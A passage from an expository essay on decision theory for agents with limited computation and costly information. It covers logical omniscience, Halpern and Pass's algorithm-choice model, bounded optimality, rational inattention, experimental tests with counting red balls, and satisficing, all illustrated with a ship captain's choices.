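Suppose someone gives the captain a ticket that pays $100 if she correctly names the billionth digit of π. A guess has one chance in ten of winning, so the ticket seems worth about $10. If she computes the digit first, the ticket is worth $100, a gain of $90. If computing it costs $120, she should guess.

Savage's theory cannot represent this guess. A state has to be a way the world could be, and the billionth digit of π is the same in every state. Suppose the digit is 7. A bet on 7 then pays $100 in every state, so Savage's theory treats it as the same act as receiving $100 for certain. If the captain would rather have $50 than the bet, the theory implies that she prefers less money to more. To satisfy the postulates, she has to give "the digit is 7" a probability of 1.

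The same goes for every theorem and for everything that follows logically from what an agent knows. Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*, and it affects ordinary decisions too. The captain's chart, tide table and engine manual together imply whether one tank of fuel will last the trip, but she doesn't know whether it will until she works it out.

In de Finetti's betting game, if the captain pays $10 for a bet on 3, she loses $10 in every possible state. This looks like a clear sign of irrationality and so appears to support the assumption, but an opponent would have to spend $120 computing the digit to be sure of winning her $10.

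### Being unsure of a theorem

Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with possibility as far as the agent knows. A proposition stays possible for her until she knows that it is false, and she can know some premises without knowing all that they imply. The captain may therefore give each digit a probability of 1/10 and revise those probabilities when she finishes the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal from the statistician Peter Walley, in which an event counts as possible unless the agent has determined that it is inconsistent with her information. Two captains with the same information can then assign different probabilities because one has spent longer looking for inconsistencies.

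The statistician I. J. Good kept the ordinary rules of probability and changed what the agent is uncertain about. In his device, an accomplice knows the digit and has written it on a card. The captain can be uncertain what is on the card without doubting any theorem. But if she also knows that the card shows the billionth digit of π, the number follows from what she knows, and the original problem returns. The device therefore works only if the description of the card omits this fact.

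In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical claims. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and proved that a computable procedure can set such prices. If no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10 for digits far enough along. This sensibly weakens de Finetti's test by counting only opponents whose strategies can be computed efficiently. But the guarantee covers the long run, so the price of a particular claim on a given day may be badly wrong. The theory also gives the captain no way to decide whether to spend the $120.

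### Choosing an algorithm

Halpern and Pass (2010), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put the cost of thinking into the utility function. Their agent chooses an algorithm M instead of an act. The algorithm receives an input t, which is the information the agent starts with, and two functions describe what it does in each state s:

- O(M, s, t) is the act that the algorithm outputs.
- C(M, s, t) is its complexity, which may be its running time, the memory it uses, the length of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.

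The expected utility of an algorithm is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum covers every combination of a state and an input. The cost can enter u in any way. To represent a deadline, for example, Halpern and Pass charge nothing for an algorithm that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and 10 for one that takes longer.

The main example is a bet on whether a number is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and receives $1 for declining to answer. The arithmetic is easier with stakes of 10 instead of 1,000. Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. A full test always gives the right answer and costs c. A quick test costs 1 and looks only for small factors, which it finds in four fifths of the numbers that aren't prime. If it finds none, its answer is "prime".

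| Algorithm | Chance of a correct answer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "prime" at once | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decline at once | – | 1 |
| Quick test | 0.9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Full test | 1 | 10 − c |

The full test is better than declining if it costs less than 9, but better than the quick test only if it costs less than 3. If the agent hasn't thought of the quick test and the full test costs 12, she should decline.

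This result depends heavily on the even odds. Only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if someone picked the number at random from that range, answering "not prime" without looking at it would have an expected utility of about 9.25, and the full test would be worth running only if it cost less than 0.75.

### Impossible states

Suppose the number is 9,991, which is 97 × 103. It isn't prime in any logically possible state, so an agent who considered only those states would do best to output "not prime" immediately, without running a test. Halpern and Pass therefore include states in which 9,991 is prime. Philosophers had already studied such "impossible possible worlds" to describe people who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. How long an algorithm runs and what it outputs are also mathematical facts, so they too may vary between states in the model.

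One could avoid some of the impossible states by having the agent choose her algorithm before she sees the number. She would then be uncertain which number she would get, and each state would be consistent. But she would still have to know how long every algorithm takes on every number, and few people know this about any algorithm.

Impossible states make the model very permissive. An agent could be certain that 97 × 103 is 9,991 and still give probability 1/2 to 9,991 being prime, and the formula for EU(M) gives her no reason to reconsider. Once she has some opinion about her algorithms, the model helps her weigh their accuracy against the computation they require. It can't replace the account Hacking and Garrabrant were looking for, of which mathematical opinions are reasonable.

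### The value of a computation

The value of information is the amount by which learning something raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice. If a storm has probability 0.5, the captain's best route has an expected utility of 3.5. If she could learn the weather first, she would sail direct when it was calm and stay in port when it wasn't, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2, or 7. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 7 − 3.5, or 3.5.

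The *value of a computation* is similarly how much running it raises the expected utility of her best choice, minus its cost. If she would otherwise decline the bet, the full primality test has a value of 9 − c. If she has already run the quick test and it found a factor, the full test is worth −c, because she knows the answer. If the quick test found none, the number is prime with probability 5/6, so answering "prime" is worth about 6.67 and the full test has a value of about 3.33 − c. She might therefore plan to run the quick test and continue only if it finds no factor. This plan has an expected utility of 9 − 0.6c and is the best of those considered here if c is between 2.5 and 3.33.

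An agent can also pay to learn about her algorithms. Halpern and Pass define the value of *computational information* as

E[sup E(u_M | what she learns)] − sup E(u_M),

where each "sup" selects the algorithm with the highest expected utility, or the limit that the algorithms approach if none is best. Suppose an algorithm costs 1 to run and has an even chance of being completely reliable. Otherwise its answers are no better than coin tosses. It is right three quarters of the time overall, so using it is worth 5 − 1, or 4. If she could find out whether it was reliable, she would use it for 9 or decline for 1, an average of 5. Finding out is therefore worth 1, although it wouldn't tell her anything about the number.

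In another of their examples, a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so on the ordinary calculation they are worthless. But if the agent has time for only 2²⁰ attempts, learning those digits raises her chance of opening the safe from about one in a million, which is worth about 95 cents, to certainty.

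Conversely, an agent may be unable to use valuable information. Suppose she wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant who will answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99 to her, because seven answers are enough to identify the number. Another informant sends her the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the number if she can factor it. If computing took no time, this informant would also be worth 99. But as far as anyone knows, factoring large numbers is very slow, so a real agent gains almost nothing.

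### Ignoring later evidence

It can be optimal to ignore evidence if reading it reduces utility. Suppose the captain and her mate want to know whether a sandbank has moved. Each report is right 70% of the time. A correct final answer adds 1 to their score, and reading each report subtracts 0.05. If they start with no evidence, they should read until one answer leads by two reports, which gives it a probability of about 0.84. This plan scores about 0.67 on average, compared with 0.65 for stopping after one report and about 0.61 for waiting for a lead of three.

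Now suppose the mate has already heard one report that the bank has moved, while the captain has heard nothing. Both then receive the same four new reports, first one that it has moved and then three that it hasn't. The mate stops after the first, convinced that the bank has moved. The captain reads all four and concludes that it hasn't. Psychologists have observed that people give too much weight to first impressions and that their beliefs can move further apart on the same evidence. Halpern and Pass use models of this kind to explain both patterns, as well as the *status quo bias*. At Harvard, older professors who already had a health plan were much less likely than new professors to enroll in a new option. If their existing plan was acceptable, comparing it with the others may not have been worth the effort.

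These models show that such behaviour can be rational, but not that it usually is. An economist who can choose the reading cost freely can fit the models to a great deal of behaviour. Testing the explanation would require measuring the cost independently, or lowering it and seeing whether people read more.

### Capping instead of charging

A theorist can also leave the utility function alone and limit what the agent can compute. As with the captain's fuel, a limit and a utility penalty lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose the full primality test takes 20 units of computing. An agent who loses one unit of utility per unit of computing will decline the bet at stakes of 10 but run the test at stakes of 1,000, while an agent limited to 10 units of computing can't run it at any stakes.

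*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews models that represent such agents as *finite automata*. A finite automaton has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them as signals arrive. It can't keep a running count of all its evidence, because the count would eventually need more states than it has.

The economist Andrea Wilson studied an automaton that receives many signals and then has to decide whether an unchanging world is good or bad. She found that the best automaton with N memory states arranges them in a line, from confidence that the world is good to confidence that it is bad. It ignores all signals except the strongest one in each direction. At either end of the line, it responds to contrary evidence only with a very low probability. Two such automata that start one state apart can therefore reach opposite conclusions from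 the same signals, as the captain and her mate did.

Halpern and colleagues study an agent in a world that can change between good and bad. In each round the agent can play safe, for a payoff of zero, or take a risk, for a positive payoff when the world is good and a negative one when it is bad. Only taking the risk produces signals. Their automaton plays safe in memory state 0 and takes the risk in all the others. Good signals move it up a state and bad signals move it down. It also occasionally moves up from state 0, which allows it to test whether the world has improved. They couldn't identify the best automaton of a given size, but they proved that as the number of memory states grows, the average payoff of their simple automaton gets as close as desired to the best possible, provided the world changes rarely enough.

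In one of their experiments, the risky act paid 1 or −1 and the world changed once every thousand rounds on average. An agent who always knew the state of the world would have averaged 0.5. An automaton with five memory states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two averaged more than 0.15. Always taking the risk would have averaged 0. This environment suited a small memory because the world stayed the same for long periods.

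### Bounded optimality

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a general definition of the best that a limited agent can do. A program is *bounded optimal* for a machine M if it is

l* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), where l ranges over the programs in L_M.

L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs program l. V is the expected value of that behaviour in the environment E, according to the utility function U.

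Unlike Halpern and Pass's utility function, U needn't include a term for computation, because slow programs act late and the environment changes in the meantime. Suppose the tide lets the captain leave port only within the next 20 minutes. A thorough navigation program would choose a route worth 3.5, but it takes 25 minutes on her computer, so she would miss the tide and stay in port, which is worth 2. A crude program takes five minutes and chooses a route worth 3. The crude program is therefore better on her computer, but the thorough one would be better on a computer twice as fast.

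As the example shows, a small change in the machine can make a program no longer optimal, and exact optimality is very difficult to prove. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex problems.

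### How hard the standard calculation is

If a fast program could always find the act with the highest expected utility, limits on computing would rarely matter. In the August preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) proves that no such program exists if some widely held conjectures are true. Earlier hardness results often relied on large networks of variables or very large sets of acts. Liu fixes the states, acts, prior probabilities and utilities, so the result would apply to the captain's table, with its two kinds of weather and three routes.

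The forecast makes the choice difficult. Liu's agent has a circuit that describes exactly how the forecaster produces a message from the weather and some random bits, but she has no table of how likely each message is in each kind of weather. A program has to pick an act given the circuit and one message. Liu counts the program as fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the combined length of the circuit's description and the message.

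Unless one act is best in every state, no fast program always picks the act with the highest expected utility. The proof encodes a hard counting problem in the forecast. The problem is to decide whether a long logical formula is true for more than half of the possible ways to make its variables true or false. One can build a forecaster whose bulletin puts the probability of a storm just above 6/11 if the answer is yes and just below if it is no. The captain's best route changes at 6/11, so a fast program that always chose correctly would also solve the counting problem fast. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this in general, a conjecture written as P ≠ PP. The result holds even if the forecaster has only two possible bulletins.

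Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. Liu requires positive utilities, so 6 is added to each of the captain's. The sheltered route is then worth 12 when the best route is worth 18, and 6 when the best is worth 8. By always taking it, she gets at least two thirds of the best possible utility without reading any bulletins. If P ≠ NP, another standard conjecture, no fast deterministic program can guarantee a larger fraction after every bulletin. The fraction depends on the arbitrary zero of the scale, and adding 106 instead would have raised it to about 95%. But on any scale with positive utilities, such a program can't guarantee a larger fraction than she could get by ignoring the forecast.

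The problem is easier if the program only has to do well on average and may occasionally fail. It can simulate the forecaster many times in each kind of weather, count how often each bulletin appears and choose the route that does best on those counts. If there are ten possible bulletins and calm and stormy weather are equally likely, Liu's bound implies that about 5,300 simulations for each kind of weather are enough to give the captain, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the best achievable average on the scale with 6 added. A thousand possible bulletins would require about 396,000 simulations. The method is no longer fast when the number of possible bulletins grows exponentially with the length of the forecaster's description. In that case, if a further conjecture that some cryptography relies on is true, no fast method can guarantee a better average than ignoring the forecast.

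These are worst-case results, so they don't show that real weather forecasts are hard to use. Most forecasters presumably don't build difficult logic problems into their forecasts. But Liu suggests that someone designing financial disclosures, for instance, might have reason to make them hard to interpret.

### Deciding how to decide

All these theories require the agent to choose an algorithm, and that choice takes thought too. Suppose the full primality test is equally likely to cost 2 or 14. Running it is then worth 8 or −4, an average of 2, while declining is worth 1. If the agent first estimates the cost, she can run the test when it costs 2 and decline when it costs 14, for an average of 4.5 minus the cost of the estimate. The estimate is therefore worth making if it costs less than 2.5. But she may not know what the estimate will cost, and finding out would take further effort, so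 each decision about how much to think seems to require another one before it.

The economist Barton Lipman proposed an answer in 1991. He started with the ordinary acts, added the ways of thinking about which act to choose, then added the ways of thinking about which of those to use, and so on. He showed that under certain conditions this process has a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every way of choosing from the set. Another level would add nothing, so the agent can choose the best option in the set.

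The levels of thinking might run out in the primality bet because perfect knowledge of the answer is worth only 9 more than declining. If each level costs at least 0.5, a procedure with more than 18 levels can't be better than declining at once. The agent can ignore all such procedures, but she still has to compare the rest.

Russell and Subramanian's definition suggests taking a designer's viewpoint instead. An engineer chooses the program in advance, and the agent only runs it. The program may include steps for deciding how long to think, if those steps are worth the time they take, but the agent never has to work out whether the program is a good choice while running it. For people, evolution, training or habit might take the engineer's place.

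Both answers seem to assume an unbounded chooser. Lipman's agent has to find the best option in an enormous set, apparently without effort. The designer has to find the best program for a machine, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates even if the program is only 1,000 bits long. Finding the best one is usually much harder than the agent's original problem. Halpern and Pass acknowledge a related gap in their own model, which is that working out the probability that an algorithm will finish in time is itself a computation. They suggest letting the algorithms also calculate the probabilities and utilities, but someone would still have to choose among those algorithms.

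The objection is decisive against using these theories as instructions. An agent without the time or computing power to calculate expected utilities can't search for the best way of approximating them either. The objection has less force if the theories only supply a standard, as Peano's axioms do for arithmetic. "This program is bounded optimal for that machine" can be true even if nobody can discover it, and a designer can often show that one program is better than another without finding the best. Halpern and colleagues did something similar with their automaton. They never found the best one of its size, but they could calculate that no agent would average more than 0.5 in their experiment, so an automaton that averaged 0.4 could improve by at most 0.1.

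## The cost of information

An agent can know every consequence of her decision table and still not know some fact about the world. The captain knows which route suits which weather, but she has to pay for a forecast, or at least spend time reading one. Theories of costly information are about how much she should learn before she acts.

### When evidence is free

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who updates by Bayes' rule. After any forecast, the captain can still choose the act she had planned, so her best act is at least as good as that one. Her probabilities after the possible forecasts average out to her present ones, so she expects to do at least as well with a free forecast as without it.

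Suppose calm weather and a storm are equally likely. Without a forecast, her best option is to sail direct, which is worth 3.5 on average. Now suppose she can get a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts calm weather, sailing direct is worth 8.6, and if it predicts a storm, staying in port is worth 2. Her average rises from 3.5 to 5.3, so the forecast is worth 1.8. A forecast that is right only 52% of the time would never change her choice, so its value would be zero.

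Good's proof assumes that every act remains available after the evidence arrives, which is why a cap on risk could give a forecast negative value. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) uses a related theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which shows that adding noise to a source of information never raises expected utility in any decision. If information is free, the captain should therefore always choose the clearer of two forecasts when the other is the same forecast with noise added. If clearer forecasts cost more, she has to decide how clear a forecast to buy.

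### Rational inattention

Economists call the standard model *rational inattention*. The agent chooses an information structure, which is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state. She sees the signal, updates her beliefs and picks the best act. She chooses the structure that maximises

G − K,

where G is her expected utility from acting on the signals and K is the cost of the structure.

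The model needs a measure of how much information a signal carries. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed *mutual information*, which Claude Shannon had introduced in his theory of communication. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum covers the probabilities of all the states. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the signal lowers entropy.

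At even odds, the entropy of the captain's beliefs is ln 2, or 0.693. A forecast that is right 80% of the time reduces it to 0.500, so the forecast carries 0.193 units of information. A 90% forecast carries 0.368 units, and a perfect one carries all 0.693. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% therefore takes 0.175 units, almost as much as going from no forecast to 80%, and raising it from 90% to 100% takes 0.325 units, nearly twice as much as going from 80% to 90%.

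One version of the model limits the agent to a fixed number of units of information. The more common version subtracts κ from her expected utility for each unit she uses. Dean and Neligh (2018) call this version the Shannon model in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*.

### The choice formula

In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed what the Shannon model implies for choice. In state ω, the agent chooses act a with probability

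P(a | ω) = P(a)e^(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ P(b)e^(u(b, ω)/κ),

where the sum covers all the acts b that are available.

- u(a, ω) is the act's utility in the true state, which influences her choice only through the signals she buys.
- κ is the price of information. The lower it is, the more strongly her choices depend on the true state.
- P(a) is how often she chooses a on average over all the states. The modeller doesn't set this number, because it follows from her utilities and her initial probabilities.
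- The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from a condition on her beliefs. In the Shannon model, the probability she gives state ω when she chooses a, divided by the probability she gives it when she chooses b, is e^((u(a, ω) − u(b, ω))/κ). Applying Bayes' rule to this ratio gives the formula. If all the options look equally good beforehand, the terms P(a) are equal and cancel, leaving the *logit* formula, which economists had long used to estimate demand. They usually explained its randomness by tastes that vary from one occasion to the next, whereas here the tastes are fixed and the randomness comes from the agent's imperfect information.

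Suppose each unit of information costs the captain 5. Her best strategy is to sail direct 58.5% of the time and stay in port otherwise. The formula then gives a 91% chance that she sails direct in calm weather and a 26% chance that she does so in a storm. Her choices yield 5.66 on average, and subtracting 1.22 for information leaves 4.44, compared with 3.5 if she learns nothing.

At this price, she never takes the sheltered route. That route was a compromise for when she couldn't tell which weather was coming, and she now does better to find out more and commit to another option. If information cost 28 per unit, she would never choose the port. She would sail direct about 97% of the time and take the sheltered route otherwise. Above a price of about 30, she would buy no information and always sail direct. The price thus determines which options she considers as well as how often she makes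 mistakes.

### Utility traded against information

The engineers Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun reached a similar formula in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), but started from the physical work needed to process information. A memory might consist of a gas particle in a box. Making the memory represent a more definite belief requires squeezing the particle into a fraction p of the box, which takes work proportional to −log p.

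They describe an agent by the probabilities of what it will do, and place three conditions on the gain in utility from A when B already holds:

- The gain is a real number that depends only on the probability of A given B.
- The gain from A and C together is the gain from A plus the gain from C once A holds.
- A more probable event brings a greater gain.

Ortega and Braun (2010) prove in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* that only a logarithm can turn the product of probabilities for a joint event into the corresponding sum of gains. The gain must therefore be α log P(A | B) for some positive α, which they interpret as the rate of exchange between utility and information.

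Now suppose the agent starts with a policy P₀, which gives the probability of each option before any deliberation, and faces new utilities U. It chooses a new policy P to maximise the *free utility*,

Σ P(x)U(x) − α Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/P₀(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its starting policy, and is zero if it hasn't moved. The best policy is

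P(x) = P₀(x)e^(U(x)/α) / Σ P₀(y)e^(U(y)/α).

For two options with utilities 1 and 0 and an even starting policy, this gives:

| Price α | Chance of choosing the better option | Cost of information | Free utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

At a price of zero, the agent is an ordinary maximiser. At a price of 1, always choosing the better option would cost 0.69 and leave 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 the agent gets by keeping its starting policy. The agent's choices also depend heavily on that starting policy. An agent that begins with a 10% chance of taking the better option takes it only 23% of the time at this price.

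*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple way to carry out such a policy. The agent draws options at random from P₀ and accepts the first that passes a random test, which better options are more likely to pass. In the example with a price of 1, it could always accept the better option and accept the worse one with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. If rejected options can be drawn again, the agent ends up with the better option 73.1% of the time, after about 1.5 draws on average. In a simulation with a million options, higher average utility took more draws, but the number of draws depended on the distribution of utilities, not the number of options.

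Ortega and Braun's axioms are harder to accept than the algorithm. They give "A or B" a higher utility than either A or B alone, because it is more probable. Jeffrey's averaging axiom rules this out, since it makes "A or B" no better than the better of the two. Ortega and Braun's utility makes more sense as the value of being free to choose between A and B, but on that reading the axioms don't show that an agent with ordinary preferences must give up utility for information at this rate.

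### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of the options

The two formulas are identical if α equals κ and P₀ is how often the agent chooses each option on average. The cost of moving away from P₀, averaged over the states, is then the mutual information between states and choices. Matějka and McKay assume this cost and derive the average policy from the agent's utilities and beliefs, whereas Ortega and Braun assume the starting policy P₀ and derive the logarithm from their axioms.

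This difference affects what the agent does when one option is better in every state. Suppose one option always has utility 1 and the other 0. Under rational inattention, the agent has nothing useful to learn about the state, so it always takes the better option. Ortega and Braun's agent takes the worse one 27% of the time if the cost of information is 1 and it starts out equally likely to choose either. Their model suits an agent that hasn't yet worked out which option is better, such as a chess player with limited time, while rational inattention suits one that understands its options perfectly but can't see the state clearly.

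Rational inattention therefore leaves out the effort of thinking. In the model, the captain easily finds the best of all possible information structures and understands every signal she buys, but Liu's results show that even a free bulletin may be too hard to interpret.

### Two conditions on choices

An observer rarely sees an agent's cost of information. Caplin and Dean assume that the observer knows the agent's utilities and initial probabilities, and has recorded how often she chooses each act in each state. They prove that some cost function can explain her choices if and only if those choices satisfy two conditions.

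*No improving action switches* requires the captain to use what she learns. Suppose there is a storm on 70% of the days when she sails direct. Sailing direct on those days has an expected utility of 0.1, while staying in port would give her 2. No cost of information can explain this choice, because it shows that she could tell those days apart from the others.

*No improving attention cycles* requires that the agent cannot raise her total expected earnings by reassigning her information among decision problems. In Caplin and Dean's example, two states are equally likely and she has to name the true one. In one problem, she earns 10 for correctly naming the first state and 20 for the second, and she is right two thirds of the time in each state. In another, either correct answer earns 10, and she is right three quarters of the time in each state. Her expected earnings are 10 and 7.5, a total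 of 17.5. If she had swapped her information between the two problems, using the more accurate information where the prize is larger, she would have expected to earn 11.25 and 6.67, a total of 17.92. The total cost of information would have been the same, so no cost function can make her choices optimal.

The observer doesn't need to know exactly what the agent believed. If the agent chose the same act after several different signals, the observer can infer only an average of her beliefs. That average is a noisier version of what she knew, so by Blackwell's theorem the observer may underestimate the value of her information in another problem but can't overestimate it.

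### Choosing a menu before learning

Another test uses choices between menus, which are sets of options. Henrique de Oliveira and colleagues study an agent who chooses a menu, gathers information, and then picks an option from the menu.

Suppose one menu pays the captain 1 for correctly naming tomorrow's weather, and another pays 1 for correctly saying whether the fish market will open. She has an even chance of guessing either answer, and learning either one costs 0.3, so each menu is worth 0.7. Now suppose she must do any learning before a coin toss decides which question she faces. She gets 0.4 on average if she learns both answers, 0.45 if she learns one, and 0.5 if she learns neither. The coin toss is therefore worth 0.5, less than either menu.

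An agent who chooses what to learn prefers either of two equally good menus to a mixture of them, because with the mixture she may incur the cost of information she can't use. This violates the independence axiom, under which the mixture should be just as good as each menu. The axiom would be right for someone whose information was fixed in advance. The agent's choices between menus can also reveal what learning costs her. If she always names the weather correctly but would exchange the first menu for a certain 0.7, finding the answer must cost her 0.3.

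### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh tested these theories in four experiments with students. In each, a screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the best answer depended on the number of red ones. The students knew beforehand how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but most didn't count. Hurrying didn't let students leave early, because they had to stay until everyone had finished.

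The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option a paid 50 points for certain, and each point was worth a 1% chance of winning $20. Option b paid less than a if there were 49 red balls (30 or 40 points, depending on the group) and slightly more if there were 51 (52 or 55 points). With so little to gain from looking closely, most students took a. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worthwhile to look closely, and students who did so sometimes discovered that b was best. Adding c raised the share choosing b when there were 51 red balls from 28.3% to 55.6%.

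If people's tastes vary at random but their information doesn't respond to the menu, adding an option can't make them choose an existing one more often. The same is true if everyone receives a noisy signal of fixed quality. The experiment counts against both explanations, though it included only 28 students.

The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. There were again 49 or 51 red balls, and 52 students earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for naming the right number. Each point was now worth a 1% chance of $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The choices of 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions.

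The Shannon model did much worse. It implies that the odds of a correct answer are e^(r/κ), where r is the reward and κ is the unit cost of information. An accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies that κ is about 7, in which case students should almost never be wrong for 95 points. Their actual accuracy of 75% implies that κ is about 86. Pooling the students could produce this pattern by itself, because some always count and others always guess. But Dean and Neligh found it within individuals too. In 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same student, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The version with a fixed capacity does no better, because it doesn't allow accuracy to rise with the reward.

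The third experiment, with 54 students, varied the initial probabilities. Take a student who, at even odds, is right 70% of the time when she says "47" instead of "53". If the initial probability of 47 rises to 60%, the Shannon model predicts that she will say "47" more often but still be right 70% of the time when she does. If it rises to 75%, she should stop looking and always say "47". As predicted, students who should have stopped looking were more likely to give the same answer every time, but most of them didn't. About 30% did, compared with at most 13% of those who should have kept looking. Among the students who should have kept looking, confidence changed significantly in only one of six comparisons.

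The Shannon model failed most clearly in the last experiment. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 values around 50, and 23 students had to say which half of the range it was in. They earned $10 for a correct answer, however close the number was to the middle. In this model, only payoffs matter, so the students should have made as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. But each ball further from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Caplin, Dean and John Leahy later proved that, within a wider class of costs, only the Shannon cost satisfies both the assumption that only payoffs matter and the prediction about confidence tested in the third experiment.

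### Is the cost function too flexible?

A critic could say that the general model passed because its conditions are easy to meet. In the second experiment, they require only that students do at least as well as guessing and that accuracy doesn't fall as the reward rises. A student would pass by always guessing, by always counting, or if her eyesight fixed her accuracy regardless of the reward. Dean and Neligh call the test undemanding. They also counted only statistically significant violations for individual students, so the 81% includes anyone whose violations were too small to detect in 50 rounds per problem.

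Caplin and Dean prove that adding the more realistic assumption that better information costs more, or that inattention costs nothing, rules out no further patterns of choice. The model also lets costs change in any way when the initial probabilities change. With data from only one decision problem, the condition on attention rules out nothing, so any level of accuracy is optimal for some cost.

With several problems, however, each choice limits the possible costs. If we treat the averages in the second experiment as one person's, she was right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 75% of the time when it earned 95. The improvement must cost her at least 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points, or she would have made it for the smaller reward, and at most 0.08 × 95 = 7.6 points, or she wouldn't have made it for the larger one. Her accuracy at the two rewards in between was about 71% and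 72.5%, which narrows the range to between about 2.6 and 5 points. The model predicts that for a reward of 80 points, she will be right between 72.5% and 75% of the time. Like an unobserved utility function, an unobserved cost can explain any single choice but not every pattern of choices.

Changing the form of the cost after each failure is the greater danger. To explain the last experiment, Dean and Neligh used a cost that makes similar states harder to tell apart. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford had developed such costs, and *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* reports that these costs predict behaviour in perceptual experiments better than mutual information does. To explain the slow response to rewards, Dean and Neligh raised mutual information to a power, or replaced entropy with a more general measure.

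Researchers continue to propose new cost functions. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, notes that almost all theorists assume a cost equal to the average change in some function of the agent's beliefs. He identifies experiments for which this assumption isn't compelling and proposes a broader class. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, introduce another family that includes both Sims's cost and the usual class.

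Extra flexibility is harmless if a cost estimated in one task predicts choices in another. Dean and Neligh fitted a power of mutual information to two experiments in which students looked at the same kind of screen. When they fitted the experiments separately, the best exponent was 4.23 in the second experiment, so the cost rose very steeply as students learned more, and 0.94 in the last, close to the Shannon model's 1. Fitting both together gave an exponent of 2.98 and a far better fit than the Shannon model's, but an exponent estimated from either experiment alone would have predicted the other badly.

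## Satisficing and other choice procedures

Theories of costly information still assume that the agent maximises, but they include the cost of information in her problem. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing maximisation. His agent decides what would be good enough, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets her standard, a procedure he called *satisficing*.

### Good enough

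Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory. Psychologists call such a threshold an *aspiration level*. The seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon argued that offers often arrive one after another, so she has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000.

Looking for a satisfactory option can take far less work than looking for the best one. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. The next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position.

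An agent whose aspiration level never changes might search forever, or stop too soon. Simon therefore suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. She can also keep it fixed and consider a wider range of options, as a more persistent agent would. Simon admitted that the principle was vague and gave no formula for either adjustment.

Satisficing also works for an agent who has several objectives and no fixed rate for trading one off against another. If the captain requires her new boat to score at least 0.7 for punctuality and 0.4 for comfort, she rejects the catamaran for its comfort score and the steamer for its punctuality score of 0.6. She takes the launch, which scores 0.75 for punctuality and 0.5 for comfort, although no weighted sum of the two scores would select it.

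The economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea into *aspiration adaptation theory*, in which the agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and adjusts the levels to what is feasible. Suppose the captain raises her standard for comfort to 0.6. No boat now meets both standards, so she has to lower one. If she lowers the comfort standard to 0.5, she takes the launch, and if she lowers the punctuality standard to 0.6, she takes the steamer. She has to decide which standard to lower first, but she doesn't have to say how much comfort a given delay is worth.

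### The best acceptance standard

In some problems, taking the first option that meets a standard also maximizes expected utility. Suppose the captain is selling an old boat. Each offer is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to her, and showing the boat to a buyer costs her 0.02. She can keep showing it for as long as she likes.

Let r be the offer she would find exactly as good as continuing to search. If the next offer is below r, she refuses it and is back where she was. With probability 1 − r the next offer is above r, and it then exceeds r by (1 − r)/2 on average. Showing the boat once more therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − r)²/2, which must equal the cost:

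(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so 1 − r = 0.2 and r = 0.8.

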